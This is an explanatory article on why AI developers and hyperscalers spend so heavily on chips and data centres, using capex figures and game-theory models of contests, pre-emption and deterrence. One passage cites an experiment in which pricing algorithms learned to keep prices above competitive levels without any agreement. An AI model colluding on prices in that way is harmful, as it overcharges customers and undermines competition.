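# Herding and competitive races in AI computing: why developers buy bigger and faster hardware

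## What AI developers are buying, and what would count as waste

Companies that build and run artificial intelligence models need very large numbers of specialised processors, housed in data centres that can draw as much electricity as a city. Since 2023 the four biggest spenders, Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent) and Meta, have increased their yearly spending on chips, buildings and power equipment nearly fivefold, and they order each new family of chips soon after the last. Investors, economists and central bankers disagree over whether this is a sensible response to demand or a race in which each company spends because the others do. The dispute is hard to settle partly because people define "too much" spending differently, and partly because different motives would lead to the same purchases.

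### The hardware and who owns it

An accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the arithmetic of AI models, which is mostly the multiplication of large tables of numbers. The best known are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). They run thousands of small calculations side by side and are several orders of magnitude faster than ordinary processors at this kind of work (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, 2026). Chip designers release accelerators in generations, which are families of products sold together. Nvidia's recent generations are, in order, Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin. A new generation normally does more computing per dollar and per watt than the one before, so a company that buys today knows that something better is coming.

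A single chip is of little use for a large model, so engineers mount chips in racks and wire the racks into a cluster, where thousands of chips can work on one job. According to *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026), a rack of ordinary servers draws perhaps 5 to 10 kilowatts, while a rack of 72 Blackwell-class GPUs can draw more than 100. The GPU rack needs liquid cooling because air can't remove that much heat. Many older data centres cannot take such racks, so a new generation of chips can require a new building as well.

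Developers use clusters for training and inference. Training builds a model. It does not depend on quick replies, so it can happen far from users, wherever power is plentiful. Inference runs the finished model for users, and it often has to happen near them because they notice delay. The distinction matters when judging waste, because paying customers use inference capacity directly, while training capacity is a bet on a model that does not exist yet.

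Most of this hardware belongs to a few hyperscalers, companies that run many very large data centres. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks chip ownership, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Klein (2026) writes in *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom* that Amazon and Oracle concentrate on selling capacity to others, while Google, Meta, Microsoft and SpaceX (which owns the developer xAI) also supply their own laboratories. OpenAI and Anthropic, frontier developers that train the most capable models, have mostly rented their computing power, but Klein quotes Anthropic's share-offering document as saying that the company is starting to develop its own data centres.

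A developer that rents computing power on a long contract commits money much as a buyer does, and the hyperscaler builds because of that contract. Van Nieuwerburgh points out that developers without a credit rating are in effect borrowing the hyperscalers' standing with lenders. The hyperscalers in turn rely on property developers, infrastructure funds and private lenders, which will supply more than half of the about $2.9 trillion needed between 2025 and 2028, according to a Morgan Stanley estimate that Van Nieuwerburgh cites. If the capacity turns out to be excessive, the loss may fall on a party other than the one that asked for it.

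Most of the money goes into computing equipment, which has a shorter useful life than the buildings and power supply. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates the cost of a 200-megawatt campus, which draws about as much power as 150,000 to 200,000 American homes. The building costs around $2.2 billion, at $11 million per megawatt, and substations and grid connections add $0.4 billion. The computing equipment costs about $5.6 billion, assuming that GPUs for training take up 70 percent of the capacity at $40 million per megawatt. Equipment therefore makes up roughly two-thirds of the $8.2 billion total. Carpinelli and colleagues find the same proportion for a 72-GPU rack, which costs about $4.5 million to deploy, or about $62,000 per GPU, including its share of land, building and cooling. The rack itself accounts for two-thirds of that cost. Alphabet's accounts show a similar split for the third quarter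 of 2026, when 65 percent of its infrastructure spending went to servers and networking, which it expects to use for six years, and 35 percent went to data centres, whose parts it expects to use for seven to forty years.

### How much they spend

Capital expenditure, or capex, is spending on assets meant to last more than a year. The table lists capex in billions of dollars by calendar year.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (guidance) | 2027 (guidance) |
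|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 53 | 83.9 | 134.7 | about 220 | "meaningfully more" |
| Alphabet | 32 | 52.5 | 91.5 | 195–205 | "increase significantly" |
| Meta | 28 | 39.2 | 72.2 | 135–145 | no figure |
| Microsoft | 41 | 75.6 | 118 | about 170 | no figure |
| Four together | 155 | 251 | 416 | 720–740 | no figure |

The 2024 column comes from Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX* (2025), an annual review of the companies' accounts, and the 2025 column from its *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective*. The 2023 company figures are the 2024 figures divided by the growth rates Platformonomics gives. The 2026 and 2027 figures come from the companies' October 2026 guidance, as collected in Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). *Fortune* reports the same numbers for Amazon and Microsoft in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) and for Meta in *Meta's revenue surges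 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026). Oracle's fiscal year ends in May, so its figures don't fit the columns. It plans to spend $90–95 billion in the year to May 2027, according to 龙's *甲骨文电话会*, a Chinese-language account of its September earnings call.

None of the four has given a spending figure for 2027. Fitzgerald thinks a combined $1 trillion is likely. Gerut cites an analysts' forecast of $1.2 trillion for technology infrastructure as a whole, and Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows about $1.1 trillion.

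The columns are not strictly comparable. Amazon's total includes warehouses and delivery vans; its cloud business, AWS, accounted for $96.5 billion of the $134.7 billion in 2025. Epoch AI notes that the companies also define capex differently. Microsoft counts equipment it acquires through finance leases (long leases that work much like a loan to buy), Meta counts only the repayments on such leases, and Alphabet counts only cash purchases. When Epoch AI applied one definition to five hyperscalers, it still found that capex grew about 72 percent a year from mid-2023 to the end of 2025, so the trend does not depend on the accounting. Capex also leaves out some of what companies have promised to pay. Fitzgerald reports that Alphabet had $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September 2026.

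Klein puts American business spending on computers, telecoms equipment and data centre shells at 2.5 percent of GDP in the third quarter of 2026, up from a steady 1.3 percent between 2009 and 2024. The increase is a little over one percent of GDP. Van Nieuwerburgh puts the telecoms and fibre boom of 1996 to 2003 at 0.8 percent and the railways between 1865 and 1890 at 2.4 percent. The categories do not match exactly, but the present boom seems to lie between the two.

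### Too much by whose measure?

Over-investment means spending above some benchmark, so the size of the spending alone can't show it. Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI and the global economy*, a bulletin of the Bank for International Settlements, that over-optimistic expectations raise "the risk of overinvestment". They are referring to spending based on mistaken beliefs. Others use the word for spending in a race that every competitor fully understands. Three benchmarks are in use.

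One benchmark for waste is the amount of spending that would bring a firm's owners the highest expected profit, given what its rivals are spending and what the firm could have known at the time. A firm may spend more than this because it misjudges demand, for example, or because its managers enjoy running the largest computing fleet.

Another is the industry's joint best level, the amounts that would give the firms the highest combined profit. Firms can exceed this level without any of them making a mistake. In an invented example, two cloud companies each earn $30 billion, and each can expand its data centres for $10 billion. If only one expands, it earns $45 billion before that cost, and its rival's earnings drop to $18 billion. If both expand, each earns $33 billion before the cost. Expanding is more profitable whatever the other firm does. It leaves a firm with $35 billion instead of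 $30 billion if the rival holds back, and $23 billion instead of $18 billion if the rival expands. So both expand and end up with $23 billion each, when they could have had $30 billion. This is an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no firm gains by changing its own choice while the others keep theirs. Economists call the cause business stealing. Of the $15 billion in earnings that a lone expander gains, $12 billion comes from its rival and only $3 billion is new.

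The widest benchmark is society's best level, which counts everyone else's gains and losses as well as the firms' profits. Those affected include customers who get cheaper or better service, other firms that learn from the research, neighbours who pay more for electricity, and anyone exposed to the risks of more powerful AI. In the invented case, the firms' joint profit falls by $14 billion when both expand. If customers gain $25 billion from the extra capacity and nobody else is affected, society comes out $11 billion ahead, so the expansion was worth making even though the two companies' shareholders have reason to regret it. If customers gain only $5 billion, society loses $9 billion. A critic and a defender of the boom may both be correct, because the same spending can be right for each firm, too high for the industry and too low for society.

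These three benchmarks apply to when developers buy as well as how much they buy. A data centre can be the right size but built two years too early. The same benchmarks can be used to judge whether scrapping a working chip for a newer one is wasteful.

A loss does not by itself show that an investment was unwise. Suppose a company builds the $8.2 billion campus when it has good reason to see a three-in-four chance of earning $14 billion from it and a one-in-four chance of earning $2 billion. The expected earnings are $11 billion, so the company should build, even though it has a one-in-four chance of losing $6.2 billion. Nor would a profit show that the company decided well if the real odds were poor and it had not tried to find out. Losses are even weaker evidence with AI hardware, because the firms are all betting on much the same thing, the future demand for AI. If that demand disappoints,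 they will lose money together. This will look like collective folly, but the combined losses will be little more evidence of bad judgment than a single loss would be. What the firms knew when they signed, and whether they used it, is better evidence of how well they decided.

### Four reasons why everyone might buy at once

At least four explanations fit the rising numbers in the table. To help distinguish them, consider what a firm would do if its rivals stopped buying and were not expected to resume soon, while customers wanted as much AI as before. Assume the firm sees that its rivals have stopped but doesn't know why.

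In a contest, every competitor pays for its own effort, and more effort brings a larger share of the prize or a better chance of winning it. Here the prize might be the leading position in AI services. The contest explanation applies to the spending that wins customers from rivals, beyond what is needed to serve them. If the rivals disappeared, the firm would have no reason for that spending and would cut it. If rivals only spent less, the firm's spending might change little, because it would also have a chance to pull ahead. In the invented case above, a firm did better by expanding even when its rival held back.

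Pre-emption is investing early to take a position before a rival does. Grid connections are an example, since Van Nieuwerburgh reports that securing one can take several years and that power is the binding constraint in many places. If its rivals stopped building, a firm with this motive would still build, but later, because it could wait for firmer evidence of demand or for the next chip generation without losing the site to someone else. The total amount it built might hardly fall in the end, so the sign of pre-emption would be a delay in building.

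Herding means doing what others do because they do it, ignoring or overriding one's own information. A firm may assume that its rivals know something it doesn't, or its managers may feel that a mistake is easier to excuse when everybody has made it. Such a firm would stop buying when its rivals stopped, even if its own orders from customers hadn't changed. A firm racing its rivals would also cut back, because it could now win with less spending, but it would still forecast strong demand. A firm that had been learning from its rivals would lower its forecast. If it then found out that a court order had forced them to stop, it would no longer have a reason to expect weaker demand and could start buying again.

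Finally, the firms may be responding to the same good news. Each sees its customers ordering more, or its models improving as it trains them with more computing power, and each would have bought the hardware even without rivals. Chittum reports an example from October 2026, when Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, told analysts that demand still exceeded supply. Such a firm would keep buying if its rivals stopped, and would probably buy more, since their customers would come looking for capacity and chips would be easier to get.

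Good news can lead to a glut if each firm responds to it and forgets that its rivals have heard it too. Economists call this competition neglect. A firm that makes this mistake would keep buying even if its rivals stopped, because its plans barely took them into account.

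## Overspending in a contest for market share

Commentators often explain the AI boom with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does what is best for itself and all of them end up worse off. Tech Trenches' *Big Tech's $364B Hypothesis Meets the $650B Reality* describes the hyperscalers' position as "a prisoner's dilemma at planetary scale". An essay on Price of Thinking likewise concludes that the spending race "is not irrational". They may be right, but rising spending doesn't show whether a race is a prisoner's dilemma, because that depends on its payoffs.

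### What a prisoner's dilemma requires

Expanding must be more profitable than holding back, whether or not the rival expands. Both firms must also earn less when both expand than when neither does. The two cloud companies invented in the previous section meet these conditions. If one of their payoffs changes, they are playing a different game. The table shows one company's profit in billions of dollars, after the $10 billion cost of expanding.

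| Game | Neither expands | It expands alone | Only its rival expands | Both expand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 30 | 35 | 18 | 23 |
| Assurance game | 30 | 28 | 18 | 23 |
| Room for one | 30 | 35 | 18 | 16 |
| Growing market | 30 | 35 | 18 | 33 |

In the assurance game, a company that expands alone earns less than if it had held back, so it expands only because it fears that its rival will. Credible promises from both companies would end that race. Promises don't help in the prisoner's dilemma, because each company would have a reason to break its promise even if it were sure that the other would keep its own. In the growing market, both companies expand and are better off for it. So two companies that are both building might be in a prisoner's dilemma, in a race that credible promises could end, or in a growing market where both benefit. If the market has room for only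 one of them to expand, a company should hold back once it knows that its rival is building.

The dilemma is also weaker when the same companies compete year after year. Suppose they face the first row of the table every year, and each holds back as long as the other does. A company that expands first gains $5 billion that year. Its rival then expands too, and the first company loses $7 billion in every later year. Unless it cares very little about the future, it does better to hold back. The hyperscalers publish their spending plans every quarter, so they could notice a rival's expansion and respond, but they have not held back. One possible reason is that data centres take years to build, which gives the first to build a long lead before the others can respond. Another is that holding back would not make them better off.

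Share prices roughly indicate whether investors think expansion pays. According to Tech Trenches, Amazon's shares fell 6 percent early in 2026 after it announced a spending plan $44 billion above analysts' expectations. Meta's rose 10 percent, although it planned to nearly double its capital spending, because it also forecast 30 percent revenue growth. The fall in Amazon's shares could mean that investors thought the company should have spent less. It is also consistent with a prisoner's dilemma, since the plan showed that the race had become more expensive for everyone.

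### A contest for a fixed prize

In these games a firm can only expand or hold back, but real companies choose how much to spend. Economists usually model that choice with the Tullock contest, named after Gordon Tullock, who used it to study lobbying. In this model, n identical firms compete for a prize V, which here is the total the market will yield before hardware costs. Each firm's share of the prize equals its share of total spending.

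Suppose a firm spends x and its rivals together spend Y. Its profit is

V · x/(x + Y) − x.

One more dollar of spending raises the firm's share and brings in V · Y/(x + Y)² dollars. The firm keeps adding dollars while this is more than 1 and stops when it equals 1. Identical firms spend the same amount in equilibrium, so Y is (n − 1)x and the total is nx. Putting these into the stopping condition gives

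x = (n − 1)V/n² for each firm, and (n − 1)V/n for all of them together.

If the prize is 100 and there are two firms, each spends 25, for a total of 50. Neither firm can gain by changing its spending alone. A firm that raised its spending to 35 would win 58 percent of the market, but its profit would fall from 25 to about 23. A firm that cut its spending to 15 would earn 22.5. With four firms, each spends 18.75, for a total of 75. For the industry, all of this spending is waste, because the prize would have been 100 anyway. If each firm had spent only a token amount, they would have split the same market and kept nearly all of the money.

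In this contest, unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, a firm's best choice depends on what its rival spends. If two firms each spend 25 and one cuts to 16, the other should cut only to 24. But if the first raises its spending to 64, the other should cut to 16, and if the first spends 100, the other should spend nothing. A very large commitment can therefore lead a rival to spend less as well as more.

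In the Tullock contest, a firm that spends slightly less than its rival gets slightly less of the market. In an all-pay auction, the biggest spender takes the whole prize and the others lose what they spent. No firm can settle on a fixed amount, because a rival could beat it with one dollar more. In equilibrium, two firms competing for a prize worth 100 each pick an amount at random between 0 and 100, with every amount equally likely. A firm that spends 60 then has a 60 percent chance of winning 100, so it breaks even on average, as it would with any other amount. Each firm spends 50 on average, so their expected total is 100, the value of the entire prize. The expected total is still 100 with more than two identical firms. The actual total can be higher. If two firms spend 80 and 70, the winner makes 20 and the loser is down 70.

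### When spending enlarges the prize

AI revenue can grow with spending, because companies with more capacity can serve more customers and train better models. Suppose total revenue is 20√X, where X is total spending, so each extra dollar adds less revenue than the last. If the firms acted as one, they would maximize their profit, 20√X − X. Another dollar of spending adds 10/√X dollars of revenue, which equals one dollar when X is 100, so they would spend 100, take in 200 and earn a profit of 100.

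If a firm spends x and all firms together spend X, the firm receives x/X of the prize, or 20x/√X. Its last dollar brings in (20/√X)(1 − x/2X), and it keeps spending until that return falls to one dollar. With n identical firms, x/X is 1/n, so they stop when √X = 20(1 − 1/2n). For four firms, √X is 17.5. Together they spend about 306, take in 350 and earn about 44, less than half of the most they could have earned together.

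| Firms | Fixed prize: total spending | Fixed prize: combined profit | Growing prize: total spending | Growing prize: revenue | Growing prize: combined profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acting as one | near 0 | near 100 | 100 | 200 | 100 |
| 2 | 50 | 50 | 225 | 300 | 75 |
| 4 | 75 | 25 | 306 | 350 | 44 |
| 10 | 90 | 10 | 361 | 380 | 19 |

The firms overspend because of business stealing. When the four firms are spending 306, one more dollar of spending brings a firm one more dollar of revenue, but only 57 cents of that is new revenue for the industry. The other 43 cents comes from sales the firm's rivals lose.

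These figures measure only the industry's loss. Society still benefits overall if users gain more from the extra capacity than the 56 in profit that the four firms give up.

The contest also makes the firms more vulnerable to weak demand. If revenue were half of what everyone expected, firms that had spent 100 between them would take in 100 and break even. The four rivals would take in 175 after spending 306, a combined loss of 131.

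Business stealing can also happen over time. In Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt's 1992 growth model, an innovator counts the profit it will make but ignores the profit it takes from the owner of the older product. The Stanford Economic Review (2026) applies this to AI and argues that companies are replacing models before society has had full use of them. That argument depends on how much use was left in the old models, because a better model usually takes over the old one's tasks and does them better.

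### Estimates from the Bank for International Settlements

*The AI investment race* (Rungcharoenkitkul, 2026), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, estimates how much firms overspend in the AI boom. It models the boom as a contest over time, in which firms compete for a few dominant positions in a market where the winners take most of the revenue. The firms can also finance their investment with debt and with stakes in one another, which makes a bust more likely and more damaging. Rungcharoenkitkul sets the model's parameters from company accounts and disclosed deals. Under assumptions that Rungcharoenkitkul describes as conservative, the firms invest about 1.5 times the socially efficient amount, and about three times the efficient amount if demand is less elastic.

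When demand is less elastic, sellers have to cut prices further to sell extra capacity, so new capacity adds less revenue. This could greatly increase overspending, because the less the market grows, the more of each firm's gain has to come from its rivals. In the square-root contest above, 10 percent more total spending raises total revenue by about 5 percent, and four rivals spend three times their joint best level. They would spend 2.4 times that level if revenue rose by about 8 percent instead, and 5.7 times if it rose by only about 2 percent. These multiples are not comparable with Rungcharoenkitkul's, because his benchmark is the best level for society.

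Dividing the $720–740 billion that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft expect to spend in 2026 by his two ratios gives a sense of scale. At a ratio of 1.5, the efficient amount would be $480–493 billion, more than the four spent in 2025. At three, it would be about $240–247 billion, slightly less than they spent in 2024. This is only an illustration, because the model covers the whole build-out rather than a single year, but it shows how much the estimate depends on the elasticity of demand. The calculation also assumes that firms are fighting over a few dominant positions. Company accounts can help to show how large the overspending would be under that assumption, but not whether the assumption is true.

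The BIS's *Annual Economic Report 2026*, published in June, draws on the same research, so it is not an independent estimate. Its economists consider total AI investment of between $2 trillion and $4.5 trillion from 2025 to 2030, a range that includes the $3–4 trillion projected by Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive. They calculate the sector's net surplus in two scenarios, one in which AI earns the full expected revenue and another in which its productivity is half as high and some of the financing deals unwind. As competition pushes investment up, the surplus shrinks, and it can become negative in the second scenario.

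The BIS report defines net surplus as revenue minus investment and debt payments, which leaves out users' gains. The BIS writes that the race "may be partly driven" by a belief that few companies will dominate. A Fortune (2026) news story dropped the qualification and presented that belief as the reason every large hyperscaler is making the same bet.

### Does the leader take most of the market?

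How much firms waste in a contest depends heavily on how the prize is divided. Derek Clark and Christian Riis analysed contests with several winners in a 1996 article, which *The AI investment race* cites. If four firms compete for a single prize of 100, they spend 75 in total. By Clark and Riis's method, they would spend only about 58 if the prize were split into two prizes of 50 and no firm could win both.

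Many people assume that AI will have a single winner. A commentary in the Taipei Times (2025) called the race "a winner-take-all game with strong network effects". Network effects make a product more valuable as more people use it. *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues more cautiously that established technology companies can keep newcomers out because they control the computing infrastructure, the training data and the channels through which products reach users.

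Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, argue the opposite. Training the world's best model is very expensive, but matching it six months later is cheap. One reason is that each further gain in capability takes a multiple of the computing power the last one took, so a developer with far less hardware is only slightly behind. Another is that algorithms keep improving, so the same capability costs less every month. Their example is DeepSeek's v3, a Chinese model that matched OpenAI's GPT-4o. They also think network effects have become weak, because developers now improve models largely by having them practise on problems in virtual environments built by engineers, which doesn't require a large user base.

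Other evidence supports them. According to the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, the number of developers working on language models for tasks such as reasoning and coding rose from 9 in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026, and the number of active models rose from 22 to 453. The OECD still considers the market dominated by a few firms, but finds that they are under strong pressure. The oiip, an Austrian institute for international affairs, finds that open models, which anyone can download, have repeatedly caught up with the best models within months. It says this may not last, because leading firms are trying to make their models harder to replicate.

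A developer that matches a rival's model six months late may lose customers in the meantime. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) provides the best available evidence on switching. It estimates that a firm level with its rivals and holding 27 percent of the market would see its share rise to 46 percent if it moved ahead by 0.3 standard deviations of capability, and drop to 14 percent if it fell behind by the same amount. These are predictions from an estimated demand curve, not counts of customers who left, but they suggest that customers move readily and that even a clear leader gets less than half of the market.

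A firm gains 19 percentage points of market share by being ahead and loses 13 by being behind. With an even chance of either, its average share would be 30 percent, compared with 27 percent if it stayed level. The paper concludes that a firm whose rivals keep pace would rather jump ahead or drop back than stay level with them. In the Tullock contest, by contrast, each extra dollar buys less market share than the one before, and identical firms end up spending the same amount. Competition between models may therefore be somewhat closer to an all-pay auction than the Tullock formula implies, although the comparison is loose because capability does not rise in proportion to spending.

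The evidence suggests that leads are valuable but short. This makes a lasting monopoly less likely, but developers keep competing because each new model is another chance to take the lead. A developer that loses its lead within months has to pay for the next one. The incentive to spend would be stronger if an early lead became permanent. RAND, an American research organisation, uses the term "decisive economic advantage" for a lead in very capable AI that reinforces itself in this way. A company that thought such an advantage even moderately likely could reasonably spend far more than the present market would justify.

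Goldstein and Salib discuss models and deliberately leave aside cloud computing and chips, where most of the capital expenditure goes. Epoch AI's estimates showed that computing power has become more concentrated, but it is concentrated among five companies, and no single winner has pushed the others out. Several of them are doing well at the same time. Microsoft's quarterly cloud revenue passed $50 billion for the first time in the results Tech Trenches discusses, and Meta's total revenue grew 26 percent in the third quarter of 2026.

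### A prize of uncertain size

Growth at several companies at once also shows that the market is not fixed in size. Microsoft, for example, still can't meet all its demand. When every cloud company is sold out, a new data centre takes little business from rivals, because it mostly serves customers they had no capacity to serve. Competing for market share would become more wasteful once capacity caught up with demand.

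Full order books don't rule out a contest among the hyperscalers' customers, however. Some of the largest are frontier developers, which rent computing power to compete with one another. A hyperscaler may be filling real orders that exist only because OpenAI and Anthropic are each trying to stay ahead. Its own accounts would not show whether this was the case.

The prize also depends on prices. Goldstein and Salib describe a possible future in which AI companies have huge revenues but very thin profit margins, because followers quickly drive prices down. A firm spending in the hope of monopoly profits would then be making a mistake by its own standards, since there would be little profit to win. The essay on Price of Thinking raises the opposite possibility, citing an experiment by Emilio Calvano and colleagues, published in 2020, in which simple pricing algorithms learned to keep prices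 well above the competitive level without any agreement. If AI companies' prices stayed high in a similar way, the prize would be larger and firms would spend more to win it.

A company may be right to invest even if the investment brings no visible gain. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) describes hyperscaler spending as partly defensive, since a company that doesn't invest may lose business customers and partnerships with model developers. It warns that such spending can still destroy value if the new capacity earns a low return, and that investors need to know whether the spending brings in new cash or only preserves the company's position. But preserving its position can be worth the money to the company. In the prisoner's dilemma above, each company's accounts would show profit falling from $30 billion to $23 billion, but not that it would have fallen to $18 billion if that company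 alone had held back.

Finally, the contest models assume that firms know the size of the prize, or at least judge it correctly on average. If a prize is equally likely to be 50 or 150, four firms that care only about average profit will spend 75 in total, just as they would for a certain prize of 100. Half the time the prize will be 50, and they will lose 25 between them. That gamble is reasonable only for a company that can absorb its share of the loss.

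Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made this point in a February 2026 interview quoted in Dubach's *AI Capex Arms Race*. If Anthropic bought enough computing power to serve $1 trillion of revenue and then took in only $800 billion, Amodei said, "there's no hedge on Earth that could stop me from going bankrupt". A company in that position has a reason to hold back whatever its rivals do, which is the opposite of what a prisoner's dilemma requires. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft have large profits from other businesses and could survive a similar shortfall, so they can justify betting more at the same odds.

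## Why firms build early instead of waiting

Competition for market share explains why firms spend more than they would like, but not why they spend so early. A company that waits a year learns more about demand and can buy a better generation of chips, but it may lose customers, or the only site with enough electricity, to a rival.

### The value of waiting

Suppose a data centre costs $10 billion, and the company can't recover the money once it has built. The data centre earns $2 billion in its first year. By the end of that year the company knows whether demand for AI is strong or weak, which are equally likely. A data centre will earn another $16 billion if demand is strong, or another $4 billion if it is weak.

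If the company builds now, it expects to earn $12 billion and make a profit of $2 billion. If it waits, it gives up the first year's earnings, but it can choose to build only if demand turns out to be strong. That gives it an even chance of a $6 billion profit, or $3 billion on average. If better chips also cut the cost of the data centre to $8 billion by then, the average rises to $4 billion. Waiting is therefore the better choice, even though building now would be profitable. Economists call this advantage the option to wait, and it exists only because the company can't undo the purchase. If it could sell the data centre for the full $10 billion when demand turned out to be weak, it should build at once.

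A rival can eliminate the option to build later by taking the site first. If there is a 50% chance of this, waiting is worth only $2 billion, the same as building now. If the chance is higher, the company should build immediately, even though it knows no more about demand than before.

David Cahn, a partner at Sequoia Capital, made a similar argument about AI in *The Game Theory of AI CapEx* (2024). He asks readers to imagine that AI will matter as much as the internet and that they control the only AI company. He argues that such a company would wait for some revenue, see how liquid cooling performs, and put new power stations in the right places before building its data centres close to fibre-optic cables. Real companies can't wait, because a competitor will take the land, power and labour that they leave. Cahn concludes that the dispute over capital expenditure is about the speed of spending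 rather than its size, so a person can believe in AI and still think that companies are building too fast.

However, the thought experiment does not isolate the fear of losing scarce sites. A sole AI company could also keep customers waiting because they would have nowhere else to go, and it might build less to keep prices high. Some of the speed that Cahn attributes to rivalry comes from ordinary competition to serve customers, which benefits those customers.

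### How pre-emption brings the date forward

In a 1985 paper, Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole modeled when two rival firms will adopt a new technology. The technology gets cheaper over time, so each firm wants to adopt it late, but each also wants to be first. The table gives invented profits, in billions of dollars, for two companies that can build at any time.

| When the first company builds | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
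|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit of the first to build | 2 | 5 | 8 | 10 | 9 |
| Profit of the second to build | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

A company that was sure of being first would build in year 4. But if it plans to, its rival can build a day earlier and take nearly all of the $10 billion. The company must then plan to build a day before its rival, and the date keeps getting earlier until year 2, when being first earns no more than being second. The two companies then earn $10 billion in total, instead of the $15 billion they would have earned if one of them had been able to wait until year 4.

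Fudenberg and Tirole also showed that this result has limits. With more than two firms, the first and the last to build need not earn the same. And if being first is worth only a little more, the firms can all adopt late, because none of them gains enough by moving first. Pre-emption should therefore be strongest for things that a rival can keep for a long time.

Pre-emption is a much better reason to secure a site with a power connection early than to buy chips early. On the 200-megawatt campus that Van Nieuwerburgh priced, the building and grid connection cost $2.6 billion, about a third of the total, and the computing equipment cost $5.6 billion. A company worried about losing the site could spend the smaller sum early and order the chips later. Meta does some of this. Its finance chief, Susan Li, told analysts in October 2025 that it was "staging data center sites so we can spring up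 capacity quickly" (Meta, 2025). Buying the chips early as well is justified only if the company has customers or research that can use them now, or if the queue for chips is too long to risk waiting.

### Building to keep rivals out

Capacity might also discourage a rival from building at all. Michael Spence argued in 1977 that an established firm could keep spare capacity as a threat, since it could flood the market if a newcomer arrived. Avinash Dixit pointed out in 1980 that the newcomer should believe the threat only if the firm would use the capacity after the newcomer entered.

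For example, suppose the price of computing power is 100 minus the total amount sold. Each unit costs 30 to build and 10 to run, and a newcomer must also pay 150 to set up. If the established firm hasn't built yet, both firms face a cost of 40 a unit. Each sells 20 units at a price of 60 and earns 400, which more than covers the newcomer's set-up cost. But if the established firm builds 36 units in advance, the 30 a unit is already spent, so it will run them all even at a low price. The newcomer could then sell only 12 units at a price of 52 and would earn 144. That is less than its set-up cost, so it stays out and the established firm earns 864.

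Building 60 units would deter the newcomer hardly more than building 40, because if the newcomer entered anyway, the established firm would do best to run only 40 and leave the rest idle. In Dixit's model, then, a firm deters rivals with capacity it would use if they entered, so idle data centres are not a sign of deterrence.

AI chips meet Dixit's condition, because most of their cost is the purchase price and the owner will run them at any price that covers electricity and upkeep. They also age quickly, so a company that wanted to deter rivals this way would have to keep buying. Cahn suspects something like this deterrence is happening, since only companies able to survive large write-offs can afford to take part. But the biggest spenders have not kept others out so far. Oracle has become a hyperscaler during the boom, and small cloud companies have found lenders and customers. Deterrence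 may become more important if lenders stop financing the weaker companies.

### The executives' case for building more

Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, told analysts in 2024 that "the risk of underinvesting is dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting" (quoted in Dubach). Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said on a call in October 2025, "We want to make sure we're not underinvesting." Meta's shares fell sharply after the call, Bloomberg reported in *Meta's 2026 Plan to Spend Even More on AI Shakes Investors* (2025).

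Zuckerberg said Meta had repeatedly built what it thought was an aggressive amount of capacity and then found profitable uses for more. If its AI researchers didn't need all of the new capacity, he said, Meta could use the rest to improve its recommendations and advertising, or sell it to the outside companies that were asking for it almost every week. In the "very worst case", Meta would have built a couple of years too early, and would take some loss on depreciation and then grow into the capacity.

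That loss could be large. If the $5.6 billion of equipment on Van Nieuwerburgh's campus loses its value evenly over six years, two idle years would cost about $1.9 billion, and the company could have bought better chips for the same money by waiting. Zuckerberg's worst case also assumes that the demand eventually arrives, and the outcome would be worse if it never did.

Executives' latest statements are no more cautious. Ruth Porat, Alphabet's president and chief investment officer, said on 12 October 2026 that companies must invest for long-term growth because "by the time you need it, it's too late" (Lake, 2026, *Alphabet President Ruth Porat on how Google is funding AI*). In the same interview she rejected a prediction by Chris Wood of the investment bank Jefferies that cheap Chinese models will take business from American ones and destroy much of the capital invested in them. She called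 it "illogical" to say that Alphabet had more demand than it could meet and yet couldn't earn a return. Nine days later Zuckerberg said that "our investments are paying off", according to Gerut.

Alphabet's accounts partly support Porat's argument. Google Cloud's revenue rose 82 percent in the second quarter of 2026, to $24.8 billion, and its operating profit more than tripled to $8.8 billion. But a company can sell all its capacity at a price too low to recover what it spent, and today's profits come from data centres already running, so we can't infer from them what those under construction will earn. In the same quarter, Alphabet's free cash flow, the cash left after capital expenditure, was negative for the first time since it went public in 2004.

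### Weighing shortage against idleness

Pichai's claim can be made exact. Operations researchers call it the newsvendor problem, after a seller who has to order newspapers before knowing how many people will want one. Let s be the cost of being one unit short of capacity, i the cost of having one unit idle, and F the chance that the capacity already planned will be enough. Another unit will be useful with a chance of 1 − F, and then it saves s. It will be idle with a chance of F, and then it costs i. A firm should add units as long as (1 − F)s is greater than F · i, which means that it should stop when

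F = s/(s + i).

If being one chip short costs a firm as much as having one chip idle, it should build enough to have an even chance of meeting all demand. If being short costs nine times as much, it should build until the chance is 90 percent. Such a firm will usually have spare capacity, so idle chips don't prove that it planned badly.

The rule can lead firms to build a great deal even when they all know total demand. Suppose demand is 100 and there are four firms. One will have the most popular model and need 55 units of capacity, while the others will need 15 each, but nobody knows which firm it will be. A firm with 15 units has a 75 percent chance of having enough, and building more doesn't raise that chance until it reaches 55. It should therefore build 55 if s/(s + i) is more than three-quarters, that is, if shortage costs more than three times as much as idleness.

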